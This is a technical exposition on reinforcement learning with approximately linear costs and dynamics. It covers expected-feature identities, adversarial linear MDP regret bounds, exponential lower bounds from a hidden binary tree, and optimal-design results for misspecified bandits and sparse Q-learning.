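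## What happens when the costs are linear in the features but the dynamics are not?

The regret theorem for approximately linear MDPs uses a single number $\zeta$ for errors in both the costs and the dynamics. Often only the dynamics are in doubt. An engineer who writes down the cost of every state and action can choose features that make this cost exactly linear, but can't choose the dynamics. Exactly linear costs give the learner one identity that holds under any dynamics. If the learner also knows the dynamics, this identity lets it learn from a small amount of data. If it doesn't know them, linear costs alone provide no guarantee.

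### A policy's cost depends only on its expected features

Let the cost at step $h$ be $c_h(s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$, with $\phi$ known and $\theta_h$ unknown. The expected features of a policy $\pi$ at step $h$ are

$$\phi_h^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

the average feature vector that the learner meets at that step when it follows $\pi$. Because $\theta_h$ does not depend on the state, the average of the dot product equals the dot product of the average. Summing over the episode gives the policy's expected total cost:

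$$V^\pi = \sum_{h=1}^H \langle\phi_h^\pi,\theta_h\rangle.$$

This step uses no property of the transitions. In the factory machine example, the features are $(1-x,\ x)$, where $x$ is the strain. If a step costs 0.2 at no strain and 1 at full strain, then $\theta = (0.2,\ 1)$, and a policy that keeps the average strain at 0.3 has an average cost of 0.44 per step, or 4.4 in total over ten steps. This holds whether the machine wears out gradually or fails suddenly, because the dynamics affect the cost only through the average strain.

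The identity reduces a policy, which may specify an action for each of millions of states, to $dH$ numbers. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Adversarial MDPs via Linear Optimization* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a learning algorithm on this reduction. The identity also limits what a learner has to find out, because two transition models that give a policy the same expected features also give it the same cost. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) treats such models as interchangeable for that policy. If each cost is only within $\zeta$ of linear, the sum is off by at most $H\zeta$.

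The learner still needs the expected features, which depend on the dynamics. It can estimate them for one policy by running that policy and averaging the observed features, with an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes. It can't do this for every policy, because with 1,000 states and ten actions there are $10^{1000}$ ways to choose actions for a single step.

### How linear dynamics supply the features of untried policies

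Under linear dynamics the learner can calculate these features instead. Let $\pi(s')$ be the action that the policy takes in the next state $s'$. Substituting $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(\cdot)\rangle$ into the definition of expected features gives

$$\phi_{h+1}^\pi = M_h^\pi\,\phi_h^\pi, \qquad M_h^\pi = \int \phi(s',\pi(s'))\,d\mu_h(s')^\top.$$

$M_h^\pi$ is a $d\times d$ matrix. It depends on what the policy does at step $h+1$, but not on how the learner reached step $h$, so data collected under any policy can be used to estimate it. With past features $\phi_i$, next states $s_i'$ and the matrix $\Lambda_h$ from LSVI-UCB, the regression estimate is

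$$\widehat M_h^\pi = \sum_i \phi(s_i',\pi(s_i'))\,\phi_i^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}.$$

The learner computes the expected features at the first step from the start state, then multiplies them by $H-1$ such matrices to get the expected features of a policy it has never run.

In the linear version of the machine, the next condition is good, worn or broken with probabilities $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ after no strain and $(0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.3)$ after full strain. Suppose the policy's next load produces a strain of 0.2 on a good machine, 0.5 on a worn one and 1 on a broken one. The average next strain is 0.23 after no strain and 0.56 after full strain, so an average strain of $m$ leads to an average next strain of $0.23 + 0.33m$. A constant strain of 0.5 and a coin flip between 0 and 1 have the same average, and both lead to 0.395.

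Now suppose that the machine stays good at any strain up to 0.7 and breaks above that. The constant strain of 0.5 leaves the machine good, with a next strain of 0.2. The coin flip breaks it half the time, so the average next strain is 0.6. The two policies have the same expected features at one step but different ones at the next, even though they follow the same rule at that next step. So no matrix can map the expected features at one step to those at the next, although new features built for these dynamics might make this possible.

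The Q-functions also stop being linear. The next step costs 1 when the strain is just above 0.7 and 0.36 when it is just below. The Q-function therefore jumps by at least 0.64 at this threshold, and any linear function of $x$ is off by at least 0.32 on one side.

A Bellman step for a policy takes a function $Q$ and returns the current cost plus the expected value of $Q$ at the next state, where the policy picks the action. Suppose there are finitely many states, and each has two actions with different features. Jin and colleagues proved that if the Bellman step for every policy turns every linear function into a linear function, the transitions must be linear.

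To see why, take two policies that differ only in one next state $x$, where one picks $a_1$ and the other $a_2$. For a linear $Q$ with weights $w$, their Bellman steps differ by

$$P_h(x\mid s,a)\,\big\langle\phi(x,a_1)-\phi(x,a_2),\,w\big\rangle.$$

If both results are linear in $\phi(s,a)$, so is their difference. The second factor doesn't depend on $s$ or $a$ and is nonzero for some $w$, so the probability of reaching $x$ must be linear in $\phi(s,a)$. The same holds for every other state.

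Nonlinear rewards do much less harm than nonlinear dynamics. *First-Order Regret in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) assumes linear transitions but allows any bounded reward function that is deterministic and known to the learner. The learner can then add the exact reward to its estimate of the next state's expected value, which is still linear in the features.

### One feature makes any known cost linear

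Any known cost function $c$ is exactly linear in the features if the designer may choose them. The designer can use $c(s,a)$ itself as the only feature, so that $d = 1$, and set $\theta = 1$. If the cost changes from step to step, so does the feature. A theorem that guaranteed fast learning from linear costs alone would therefore apply to every decision process with a known cost function, including the hardest ones.

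A binary tree shows how hard such a process can be. In each episode the learner makes 20 choices between left and right and ends at one of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. One leaf costs 0 and all the others cost 1. The learner knows which leaf costs 0, but it doesn't know which choices lead to which leaf. The only feature is the cost, which is 0 everywhere before the leaves.

Each episode tests one path, and a failure rules out only that path. If every path is equally likely to be the right one, a learner that never repeats a path needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find it, and no other search order does better. A simulator that could start from any state would not help, because each query about a last choice still tests only one path. Doubling the number of choices to 40 raises the average to about 550 billion episodes, roughly a million times as many, whereas a bound proportional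 to $H^4$ would rise only 16-fold.

The identity still holds in the tree. The right path has an expected feature of 0 at the leaf and every other path has 1, so the learner knows which value to look for but not which path has it. The regret theorem for misspecified models gives no useful guarantee here. The feature is 0 at every choice, so every linear model gives every next state probability zero, which makes $\zeta = 1$, the largest possible error.

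### Known dynamics make the problem a linear bandit

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish three levels of access to an environment. At the first, the learner can only act in the environment. At the second, it can also query a simulator from any state. At the third, it knows the whole transition function, which makes the hidden tree trivial because the learner can find the path to the good leaf without running an episode.

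The same is true of nonlinear dynamics in general. A learner given the dynamics can compute the expected features of every policy in advance, so only the $dH$ numbers in $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H$ remain unknown. The problem is then a linear bandit, a one-step choice among options ("arms") whose average payoffs are linear in known vectors. Each policy $\pi$ is an arm with vector $\phi^\pi = (\phi_1^\pi,\dots,\phi_H^\pi)$.

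A short argument shows how little data this takes if the costs are fixed, lie between 0 and 1, and reach the learner without noise:

1. Before each episode, the learner considers every set of cost vectors that fits all the costs it has seen and keeps all costs between 0 and 1.
2. It runs the policy that has the lowest total cost under any of these candidates. The true cost vectors are among the candidates, so its estimate is never above the cost of the best policy.
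3. The estimate can be wrong only at a step where the learner meets a feature vector outside the span of those it has already seen at that step. Inside the span, past observations determine the cost exactly.
4. Each such surprise costs at most 1 and adds a dimension to the span. There are only $d$ dimensions at each of $H$ steps, so the expected regret over any number of episodes is at most $dH$.

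With $d = H = 10$, the learner loses at most 100 in total, as much as in ten of the worst possible episodes, regardless of the number of states or how nonlinear the dynamics are. If the costs are noisy, the learner has to average repeated observations, but the number of episodes it needs is still polynomial in $d$ and $H$.

The computation may be slow, because finding the best policy for a single candidate cost requires planning through the full nonlinear dynamics. Without further structure, the planning time grows with the number of states. Step 2 also requires searching over the candidates. The costs must be exactly linear too, since Du and colleagues proved that approximately linear rewards can require exponentially many episodes even if the transitions are known.

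### Exact costs and nearly linear dynamics

Now suppose the costs are exactly linear, but the learner doesn't know the dynamics, which are within $\zeta$ of linear in total variation distance. The one-step error in the Q-function falls only from $(H+1)\zeta$ to $H\zeta$, because exact costs remove only the cost's share of it. When $H = 10$, this is a reduction of 9 per cent.

More careful accounting gives a somewhat larger reduction. With $H-h$ steps left after step $h$, the next state's value is at most $H-h$, so the dynamics contribute at most $(H-h)\zeta$ to the error at that step. Summed over the episode, the one-step errors fall from $\tfrac12H(H+1)\zeta$ to $\tfrac12H(H-1)\zeta$, a fractional reduction of $2/(H+1)$. Exact costs therefore remove the whole error when $H=1$, where there are no dynamics, two thirds of it when $H=2$, 18 per cent when $H=10$ and 2 per cent when $H=100$.

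Exact dynamics help much more than exact costs. If the transitions are exactly linear and only the costs are off by $\zeta$, the expected next value is linear for every value function and the one-step error is $\zeta$. The same regret proof gives an extra loss of order $\zeta dH$ per episode instead of $\zeta dH^2$. With $d = H = 10$, $\zeta = 0.001$, and constants and logarithms set to one, the extra loss is 0.1 per episode with exact dynamics and about 0.9 with exact costs.

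### When the costs change in every episode

Researchers have used expected features most in adversarial linear MDPs, where the transitions stay fixed but an adversary may choose a new cost vector $\theta_{k,h}$ for every episode $k$. Regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the costs of the actions it takes. Expected features suit this problem because they depend on the dynamics and not on the costs, so the learner's estimates of them remain valid when the costs change.

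If the learner doesn't know the transitions, its main difficulty is estimating the expected features of many policies at once. Kong and colleagues first explore until their regression is accurate for every policy in a finite list, and then run a bandit algorithm over the list. They need a separate exploration phase because a regression estimate of the transitions can contain negative probabilities, which makes the errors hard to control while data are scarce. They also assume that some policy explores every direction of feature space.

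Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, removed both the separate phase and the assumption. Their algorithm accepts only estimates in which the probabilities of visiting each state form a valid distribution. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{d^7H^7K}$, which grows with $K$ at the best possible rate, but it has to process an exponentially long list of policies. They also proved regret of order $K^{3/4}$ for a second algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

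*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) combines computational efficiency with rate-optimal regret. Its algorithm maintains a convex region that contains the expected features of all policies, and a linear-bandit method proposes target points in that region. For each target, the algorithm either finds a mixture of policies whose average features are within a bounded distance of it, or finds a hyperplane that separates the target from all achievable features and uses it to shrink the region. The regret is of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$, even if the learner sees only the total cost of each episode.

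The table compares results for bandit feedback without a simulator. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the average loss falls to 0.01, with every factor that does not depend on $K$ set to one.

| Result | Assumption on the dynamics | Growth of regret | Polynomial time | Episodes to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, 2023 | linear, unknown, can be fully explored | $K^{4/5}$ | no | $10^{10}$ |
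| Liu and colleagues, 2023, second algorithm | linear, unknown | $K^{3/4}$ | yes | $10^8$ |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023, first algorithm | linear, unknown | $\sqrt K$ | no | $10^4$ |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | linear, unknown | $\sqrt K$ | yes | $10^4$ |

All four results assume exactly linear dynamics. Some work keeps this assumption even when the learner knows the dynamics. For example, Neu and Olkhovskaya (2020), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Bandit Feedback*, prove regret of order $\sqrt{dHK}$ for a learner with perfect knowledge of the transitions, which must be linear.

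The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues defines a misspecified model only as a tool in the proof. To make an infinite state space finite, the algorithm rounds every feature vector to a grid with spacing $1/K$, which turns an exactly linear process into one with an error of $\zeta = d/K$. This error adds $2\zeta H$ to the bound on each estimate, and it shrinks as $K$ grows. If the error did not shrink, the squared errors of a wrong model could add up in proportion to $K$, while the algorithm accepts only estimates that fit past data to within a tolerance that grows logarithmically with $K$.

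The 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues shows how a lasting error would affect the regret, which it splits into two terms. The first, of order $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}\sqrt K$, comes from the bandit method and would remain even if the learner knew every policy's expected features. Its derivation uses the identity but not the transitions. The second is of order $d^2H^2\sqrt{K\sum_k\varepsilon_k^2}$, where $\varepsilon_k$ bounds the distance between the target features and those the learner achieves in episode $k$. Linear dynamics make $\varepsilon_k$ shrink as data accumulate.

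If this distance could not fall below some fixed $\varepsilon$, the second term would be $d^2H^2\varepsilon$ per episode. With $d = H = 10$ and constants set to one, the term would be $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, and the bound would be uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ were below 0.001. Nonlinear dynamics would create such a floor, and regression could raise it above $\zeta$ through the amplification described in the previous section.

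Even when the dynamics are exactly linear, the guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know them. At $d = H = 10$, the first term alone falls below the maximum possible loss after about a million episodes, and the full bound does so after about $10^{17}$.

### Linear costs with more general dynamics

A few results relax the assumption that the dynamics are linear. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lists one that assumes only that the Q-functions are linear. With a simulator, its regret is of order $d^{2/3}H^2K^{2/3}$. Without a simulator, the same work requires a linear MDP, and its regret grows like $K^{14/15}$. At that rate, the average regret per episode would take $10^{30}$ episodes to reach 0.01.

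Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, allow any fixed dynamics. They show that learning is essentially no harder when the costs change every episode than when they are fixed, provided the set of possible cost functions is convex, as it is for linear costs with weights in a ball. Their regret bound has one part for identifying the right model and policy and another for exploring. The first part grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate policies and transition models.

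The hidden tree shows why the second part matters. The good leaf could be in about a million places, and the learner has about a million paths to choose from, so the two logarithms add up to only 28. But running one path gives almost no information about the others, so the learner can still need half a million episodes to find the good leaf.

The other 2025 paper by the same three researchers adds conditions that limit how much exploration is needed. It assumes that costs are linear in known features. For several general kinds of dynamics, it gives the first guarantees under bandit feedback that don't depend on the number of candidate transition models. One kind is "coverable" dynamics, where a single distribution over states and actions gives every pair at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy gives it. If the value functions also satisfy a closure condition under Bellman steps,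 the regret grows like $K^{3/4}$. In the hidden tree, $C$ is at least 1,048,576, because there are that many last choices and each is certain under some policy. For another kind, defined by a low-dimensional structure in the prediction errors, the regret grows like $K^{5/6}$ or $K^{13/15}$, depending on how the learner has to collect its data.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020) instead assumes that the learner starts with a family of transition models that contains the true one, and aims for regret that grows more slowly than $K$ for any such family. The hidden tree is compatible with this aim. Its family has about a million members, and the average loss of a learner that tries one path after another tends to zero, but it is small only once $K$ is far beyond half a million.

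## How much of the loss can no algorithm avoid?

The regret theorem for LSVI-UCB allows an extra loss of $\zeta dH^2$ per episode. Some of that loss may come from the algorithm or its analysis. To measure how much is unavoidable, researchers construct environments in which every learner does badly. The first such result for approximately linear models rules out efficient learning when the loss must be close to the model's own error. If a loss of roughly $\sqrt d$ times that error is acceptable, a learner needs little data, at least in one-step problems and in problems with a simulator.

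### One rewarding leaf

Du and colleagues use a binary tree with $H$ levels. The learner starts at the root, goes left or right at each level, and ends at one of $2^{H-1}$ leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0. The learner knows how to reach every leaf but not which one gives the reward, which is the reverse of its situation in the previous section's hidden tree.

The proof places the good leaf at random. Every episode returns 0 until the learner reaches that leaf, so each failed episode rules out only one leaf. The learner can therefore do no better than follow a list of leaves fixed in advance. For that list to contain the good leaf with probability 0.9, it must include about 90 per cent of the leaves.

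That is true of any needle-in-a-haystack search. The new part of the proof is a set of features in which the optimal Q-function is almost linear. At each level, this function is 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 for all the others. One feature per pair would represent it exactly, but a tree with 20 levels has about two million pairs. Du and colleagues instead give each state a random unit vector with $d/2$ coordinates. This vector fills the first half of the feature vector if the action is "left" and the second half if the action is "right", and the other half is zero.

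Random unit vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 2,500 coordinates, the dot product of two of them is typically about 0.02 in size. If the weights equal the features of the one good pair, the linear prediction at that pair is exactly 1. At any other pair it is 0 or the dot product of two nearly perpendicular vectors, which is at most some small $\delta$ in size. The Q-function of every other policy is also zero except at that pair, so it is just as close to linear. A constant times $H/\delta^2$ dimensions are enough for all $2^H$ vectors.

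The resulting theorem concerns learners that must find a policy within $\tfrac12$ of the best with probability 0.9, when total reward is at most 1. Some environments whose Q-functions are all within $\delta$ of linear require a number of episodes of order

$$\min\big(|\mathcal S|,\ 2^H,\ \exp(d\delta^2/16)\big),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The bound holds even if the learner knows all the transitions.

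With $\delta = 0.2$, $d = 5{,}000$ and $H = 20$, the first two terms are each about a million. The third, $e^{12.5}$, is the smallest, so the bound is about 268,000 episodes before constants. The construction as written fits only 18 levels into 5,000 features, and testing 90 per cent of its 131,072 leaves takes about 118,000 episodes. Du and colleagues quote a sharper estimate of how nearly perpendicular random vectors are, under which 5,000 features are enough for all 20 levels. Testing 90 per cent of the leaves then takes about 472,000 episodes.

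If the rewards were exactly linear in these features, the rewards at no more than 5,000 well-chosen leaves would determine all the others. With an error of 0.2, they no longer do. Suppose the learner has tested every leaf but one and has always received 0. A linear model whose weights equal the features that lead to the untested leaf predicts 1 for that leaf and between $-0.2$ and 0.2 for every other. The data are consistent with this model, and a similar model exists for any other leaf left untested.

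With the same 5,000 features, the bound falls sharply as the error shrinks, from 268,000 episodes at $\delta = 0.2$ to 23 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 2 at $\delta = 0.05$. It reaches its full value of $2^H$ only when $\delta$ is above about $3.3\sqrt{H/d}$, which is 0.21 here.

Du and colleagues argue that the example is not pathological, since almost any random choice of features produces it. That is a fair point about the features, but the reward is an extreme case, because the learner gets no signal until it has made every choice correctly. Du and colleagues add that assumptions about the rewards could be crucial.

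They also show that a linear rule for the best action cannot replace accurate values. If "left" has the feature $+1$ and "right" has the feature $-1$, then at each level a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ picks the correct turn on the path to the good leaf, so a single feature represents the optimal policy exactly. The learner still has to search the leaves to find the good one.

### Small errors in a very large number of next states

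A second version of the theorem gives the same exponential bound when a linear model predicts the probability of each next state to within $\delta$. This does not contradict the polynomial guarantee for $\zeta$-approximate linear MDPs, because that guarantee requires a small error in total variation distance.

In the tree, only one state-action pair leads to each state $s'$. Let $\mu_h(s')$ be the feature vector of that pair. The predicted probability of $s'$ after $(s,a)$ is then the dot product of $\mu_h(s')$ and the feature vector of $(s,a)$. It equals 1 for the true next state and is at most $\delta$ in absolute value for every other state, so each predicted probability is accurate to within $\delta$.

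The last level of the 18-level tree has 131,072 states, though. For the half that the same action leads to, the true probability is 0, but the model's predictions are typically 0.016 in size, positive or negative. The positive ones add up to about 520, which is the "probability" the model assigns to landing in one of those states, an event that cannot happen. A learner that uses such a model to average the values of next states can be wrong by hundreds of times the largest value.

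Neither a different choice of $\mu_h$ nor a different set of 5,000 features would help. The true transition probabilities form a table with one row for each of the $N = 131{,}072$ state-action pairs just before the last level and one column for each state they lead to. In the right order, this table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a linear model is within $\zeta$ of it in total variation distance.

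1. Each diagonal entry of the model's table is at least $1-\zeta$, so the diagonal adds up to at least $N(1-\zeta)$.
2. The absolute values in each row add up to at most $1+2\zeta$, so no eigenvalue of the table is larger than that.
3. The table is a product of matrices with $d$ columns and $d$ rows, so it has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and their sum equals the sum of the diagonal. Hence $N(1-\zeta) \le d(1+2\zeta)$.

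With $d = 5{,}000$ this gives $\zeta \ge 0.89$, close to 1, the value for a model that predicts nothing. A process can therefore be within 0.2 of linear in every entry and about as far from linear as possible in total variation. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the entrywise condition may be weak and that total variation allows polynomial guarantees.

The version of the theorem for Q-functions bounds the error of the values themselves, not the weaker measure, so it is compatible with the LSVI-UCB guarantee for a different reason. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $H = 20$, that guarantee is informative only if $\zeta$ is below $1/(dH)$, or 0.00001, and at that accuracy the Q-functions are too close to linear for the exponential bound to conflict with it.

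### What a learner can find if it accepts a larger loss

Lattimore and colleagues moved the tree's argument to a one-step problem with $k$ actions. The learner can query the reward of any action without noise, and each reward is within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of $d$ known features. For some feature sets, finding an action within $c\,\varepsilon$ of the best takes an expected

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{d-1}{8c^2}\Big)$$

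queries or more, if there are enough actions. They then proved that for every feature set, however many actions there are, about $4d\log\log d + 16$ queries are enough to find an action within $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. For 1,000 features the two results give the following numbers.

| Loss the learner accepts | Queries |
|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon$ | at least $1.8\times10^{13}$ for some features |
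| $3\varepsilon$ | at least 530,000 for some features |
| $5\varepsilon$ | at least 74 for some features |
| $92\varepsilon$ | at most about 7,750 for all features |

The positive result comes from choosing the queries well:

1. Choose a set of actions and give each one a weight $\rho(a)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $G = \sum_a\rho(a)\,aa^\top$, where $a$ stands for an action's feature vector. The uncertainty about an action $b$ is $\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}$, much like the quantity $u_h$ in LSVI-UCB.
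2. Make the largest uncertainty over all actions as small as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that its smallest possible value is exactly $\sqrt d$. With only $4d\log\log d+16$ actions the learner can get it down to $\sqrt{2d}$.
3. Query those actions and fit a linear function to their rewards by least squares with weights $\rho$.
4. Write $\Delta_a$ for the model's error at $a$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. The fitted function differs from the true linear part at $b$ by
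$$\Big|\sum_a\rho(a)\,\Delta_a\,b^\top G^{-1}a\Big| \le \varepsilon\sum_a\rho(a)\,\big|b^\top G^{-1}a\big| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2d}.$$
5. Each estimate is therefore within $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the true reward. Taking the action with the highest estimate costs at most twice that.

For the factory machine with features $(1-x,\ x)$, the best design puts half the queries at strain 0 and half at strain 1. If the model's error is at most 0.1, the fitted line is off by at most 0.1 at every strain, because it interpolates between the two ends. With data only at strains 0.4 and 0.6, the fitted line was off by 0.5 at full strain.

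In high dimensions, even the best design can amplify the error by the full factor of $\sqrt d$. Suppose the actions are the $d$ unit vectors along the axes and the unit vector $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$. The design queries the $d$ axis actions and estimates the last action's reward as the sum of their rewards divided by $\sqrt d$. If each reward is too high by $\varepsilon$, the estimate is too high by $\varepsilon d/\sqrt d = \varepsilon\sqrt d$. One extra query of the last action would fix the problem here, but the haystack has too many such actions to check.

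Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, use the eluder dimension to reconcile the exponential bound with earlier positive results. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of times in a row that a new action can surprise a learner that remembers all the earlier ones. According to Lattimore and colleagues, Van Roy and Dong also prove a variation on the $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ result.

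The upper and lower limits both contain the factor $\sqrt d$, but their values are far apart. With 1,000 features and a million actions, the lower limit on the loss is about $3\varepsilon$ and the upper limit is $92\varepsilon$. Most of the difference comes from constants and a logarithm of the number of actions.

Both limits are also for the worst feature set. Lattimore and colleagues measure the amplification for a particular feature set with a number $\lambda_q$. Suppose the learner chooses the best $q$ actions to query. Then $\lambda_q$ is the largest possible ratio between a linear function's maximum absolute value over all actions and its maximum absolute value over the queried ones. With $q$ queries the learner can estimate every reward to within about $\varepsilon(1+2\lambda_q)$, and no method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon(1+\lambda_q)$. If every feature vector is a weighted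 average of $q$ of them, as with the two ends of the machine's strain scale, then $\lambda_q = 1$ and these bounds do not depend on the dimension. An engineer who can choose the features could check $\lambda_q$ in advance, although searching over query sets may take a lot of computation.

### Regret when the learner pays for its queries

The same design gives a bandit algorithm for noisy rewards. In each phase the learner computes a near-optimal design for the actions still in play, tries each in proportion to its weight, fits a linear function, drops the actions that look clearly worse than the best, and doubles the length of the next phase. Over $n$ rounds the regret is at most of order

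$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)} + \varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\log n.$$

The learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$, but not knowing it adds a factor of $\log n$ to the second term, because each phase may drop the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. If the learner knows $\varepsilon$, it can drop actions more cautiously, which removes the factor. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* lists a later method for Gaussian process bandits that reaches the same $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round when its kernel is linear.

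Lattimore and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For some features, every algorithm has regret of at least

$$\varepsilon\,\min\!\Big(n,\ \frac{k-1}{2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\log k}}$$

on some rewards. The minimum in this formula limits what "unavoidable" means. The loss grows with every round only while the number of rounds is below about half the number of actions. After that, a learner could have tested the actions one by one and ignored the features. An algorithm from 2017 by Ghosh and colleagues exploits this. It tests whether the rewards are linear and, if they are not, switches to treating the actions as unrelated. Where that test is cheap, its regret is of order $\min(\sqrt k, d)\sqrt n$, with no term proportional to $n$.

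### Longer problems with a simulator

The design argument extends to sequential problems if the learner has a generative model, a simulator it can query from any state. Lattimore and colleagues assume that the Q-function of every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of linear. They use discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$.

Their learner chooses a core set of state-action pairs by a near-optimal design over all the feature vectors. From each pair it simulates the current policy many times and averages the total rewards. It then uses the weighted regression to extend these averages to all other pairs, switches to the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and repeats. The final policy loses at most order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the learner uses on the order of $d/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$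 samples up to logarithms, regardless of the number of states.

Every round of simulation measures the current policy's real rewards far into the future, so the regression never fits its own earlier output and errors do not multiply from step to step. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from repeating policy improvement with imperfect estimates, and the other comes from acting on the last estimate. Lattimore and colleagues believe that neither factor can be removed.

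In a $\zeta$-approximate linear MDP, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as $2H\zeta$. With $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the loss becomes roughly $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^3$. Its dependence on $d$ is better than in the LSVI-UCB bound, but its dependence on $H$ is worse, partly because the assumption covers only the Q-functions, not the dynamics. The computation is also less attractive than the sample count because finding the design requires looking at the features of every state.

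### The floor for approximately linear MDPs

None of these bounds applies directly to a learner that acts in a process whose dynamics are close to linear in total variation. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers that case with a chain of states. At each step, the action either moves the learner one state along the chain or sends it to a final state that gives a reward at every remaining step. The probability of moving to the final state is about $1/H$ plus a small amount that depends on the action and is within $\zeta$ of linear in the features.

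Finding the best action at a given step is a misspecified bandit problem with $2^{d-4}$ actions. The learner reaches each of the first $H/2$ steps with a probability that does not shrink as $H$ grows, so it faces $H/2$ separate bandit problems. In each one, its probability of a jump is lower than the best action's by order $\zeta\sqrt d$, and when it misses a jump it loses a share of the remaining rewards.

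Hu and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode pays at most 1, and their $T$ counts episodes. In their units, with $K$ episodes, the regret is at least of order $d\sqrt{HK} + \zeta\sqrt d\,HK$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, everything is $H$ times larger:

$$\text{Regret}(K) \gtrsim d\sqrt{H^3K} + \zeta\sqrt d\,H^2K = d\sqrt{H^3K} + \zeta\sqrt d\,HT,$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to constants and logarithms" and $T = KH$ as before. The change of scale leaves $\zeta$ alone because the rewards in this construction are exactly linear and only the transitions are wrong. The first term agrees with the lower bound for exact linear MDPs.

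Misspecified dynamics alone can force a loss of order $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ per episode, so having exactly linear costs reduces the unavoidable loss by at most a constant factor.

The LSVI-UCB bound is larger than this floor by a factor of $\sqrt d$. With $d = 100$, $H = 10$, $\zeta = 0.001$, and constants and logarithms set to one, the floor is 1 per episode and the LSVI-UCB bound is 10, which is the full range of an episode's total reward. The extra factor is not inherent to the problem, since Hu and colleagues quote a bound for ELEANOR whose misspecification term has the same $\sqrt d$ and, after the change of scale, the same $H^2$ as the floor. ELEANOR has no known efficient implementation.

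Two details weaken the lower bound in practice. First, the proof multiplies the bandit losses by 0.02 and counts only half of the steps, so the proved constant is at most about 0.01. Second, the bound can hold only for a limited number of episodes, although the printed statement sets no upper limit. The process has $H+2$ states and $2^{d-4}$ actions, so a tabular learner that ignored the features would eventually have an average loss near zero. This would happen soon for $d = 10$, which gives 64 actions, but not in any realistic number of episodes for $d = 100$, which gives about $8\times10^{28}$.

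*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* goes further and states that a loss proportional to $K$ is unavoidable in general, even for an oracle learner. This is true for worst-case errors as long as the environment is too large to learn state by state. Some models with errors can avoid this loss, such as those discussed in an earlier section that still rank the best action first.

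### Structure that lowers the floor

The haystack example needs nonzero weights on thousands of features. If only a few features matter, the learner has far fewer linear functions to consider. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) assumes that the optimal Q-function is within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function with at most $k$ nonzero weights at each step. The learner does not know which features have nonzero weights.

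A natural approach would fit the last step first and work backwards, but it fails. Even with one feature in a one-step problem, estimating the reward of every action with an error below $2\varepsilon$ requires testing at least 90 per cent of the actions. Each step could therefore double the error, and 20 steps would multiply it by about a million. The algorithm of Du, Yang and Wang avoids this by checking its estimates only on the states that its own policy visits:

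1. For each step, it lists a finite grid of candidate weight vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries.
2. Working forwards from the first step, it picks the candidate that predicts the highest average value for the states it reaches.
3. It runs the resulting policy. At each step it compares the average prediction with the average reward plus the next step's prediction.
4. If the averages agree closely at every step, it stops. Otherwise it deletes the candidate at each step where the prediction was too high, and tries again.

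With high probability, the algorithm never deletes the grid points closest to the true weights, so its estimate of the starting value stays optimistic. When it stops, the loss is at most $2H\varepsilon$ plus terms that more data and a finer grid can make as small as desired. The $2H\varepsilon$ term does not depend on $d$. In a $\zeta$-approximate linear MDP with such weights, it would be of order $\zeta H^2$, which is smaller than the general lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

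The number of samples grows like $d^k$, so the method is practical only for very small $k$. With 100 features and a grid spacing of 0.1, each step has at most 4,100 candidates for $k=1$, about 8.3 million for $k=2$ and about 11 billion for $k=3$. The algorithm may have to delete most of them.

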